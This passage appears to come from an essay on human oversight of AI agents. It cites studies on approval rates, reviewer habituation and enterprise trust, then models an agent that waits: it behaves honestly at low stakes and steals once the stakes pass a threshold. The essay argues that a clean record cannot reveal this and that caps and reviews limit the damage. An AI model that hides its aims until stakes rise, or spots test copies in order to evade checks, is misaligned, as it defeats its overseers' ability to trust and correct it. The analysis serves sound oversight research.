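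People don't always supervise agents more closely on harder tasks. When agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models worked on the simplest tasks, a person was involved in some way in 87% of their actions, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks. As Anthropic points out, approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. As a result, people often give an agent the most freedom on tasks where its record on simple work is the least useful guide to how it will perform. The stakes were mostly low, since only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. A Claude model made these classifications and tended to overestimate how often people were involved.

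When people check an agent's work less closely over time, it is hard to tell whether the agent has earned that trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

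Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who trusted the agents for good reasons would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. That argument isn't very strong, since better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and all four main agents received updates during the study. Without a measure of how good the code was, both explanations remain possible.

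Companies seem more hesitant than individual users. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys of companies that use autonomous agents. The share that allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Opinion rarely moves that far in a month, so a different mix of respondents may account for some of the drop.

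Business spending data suggest the same. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of companies' weekly AI use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card payments. If many agents worked around the clock, Sunday's share should be higher. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use, though the data show only when agents run, not how carefully anyone checks the results.

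*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy. Reliability came up in 66% of answers, and 59% asked for agents that stay within set bounds, show what they are doing or make their changes easy to undo. Many developers therefore want both fewer failures and protection from those that still happen.

### An agent that waits

Both clean records and switching rules use past behaviour to predict future behaviour. That fails if an agent behaves well only while the stakes are low. In the repeated example, an agent that would steal any stake above 10 steals nothing below that level, just like an agent that would never steal. A clean record at those lower stakes is evidence about accidents, but not about which kind of agent the owner has. An owner who initially sees a 5% chance that the agent is the first kind should therefore still see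 a 5% chance after 299 clean intervals.

The owner could try to uncover the agent's aim by giving it a copy of the accounts with a much larger sum within reach. That works only if the agent can't tell the copy from the real accounts.

The owner can limit the damage without knowing the agent's aim. If the agent can pay out at most $10,000 between reviews, and the next review catches the theft, a thief gets at most $10,000 however long it has waited. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) supports this approach. If a principal doesn't know an agent's bias and large losses hurt the principal disproportionately, it is better to set the same cap for every agent than to offer a choice of terms in the hope that different agents will choose differently.

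To keep the cap, the owner has to pay for reviews even if the agent is honest. Suppose the owner could now bear to lose $20,000 and considered reviewing every ten human-hours instead of every five. That would save four reviews, or $240, per job, but it would let the agent steal up to $10,000 more. Even ignoring accidents, the change is worthwhile only if the chance that the agent steals the extra money during a job is below 2.4%, which good behaviour under the lower cap can't establish.
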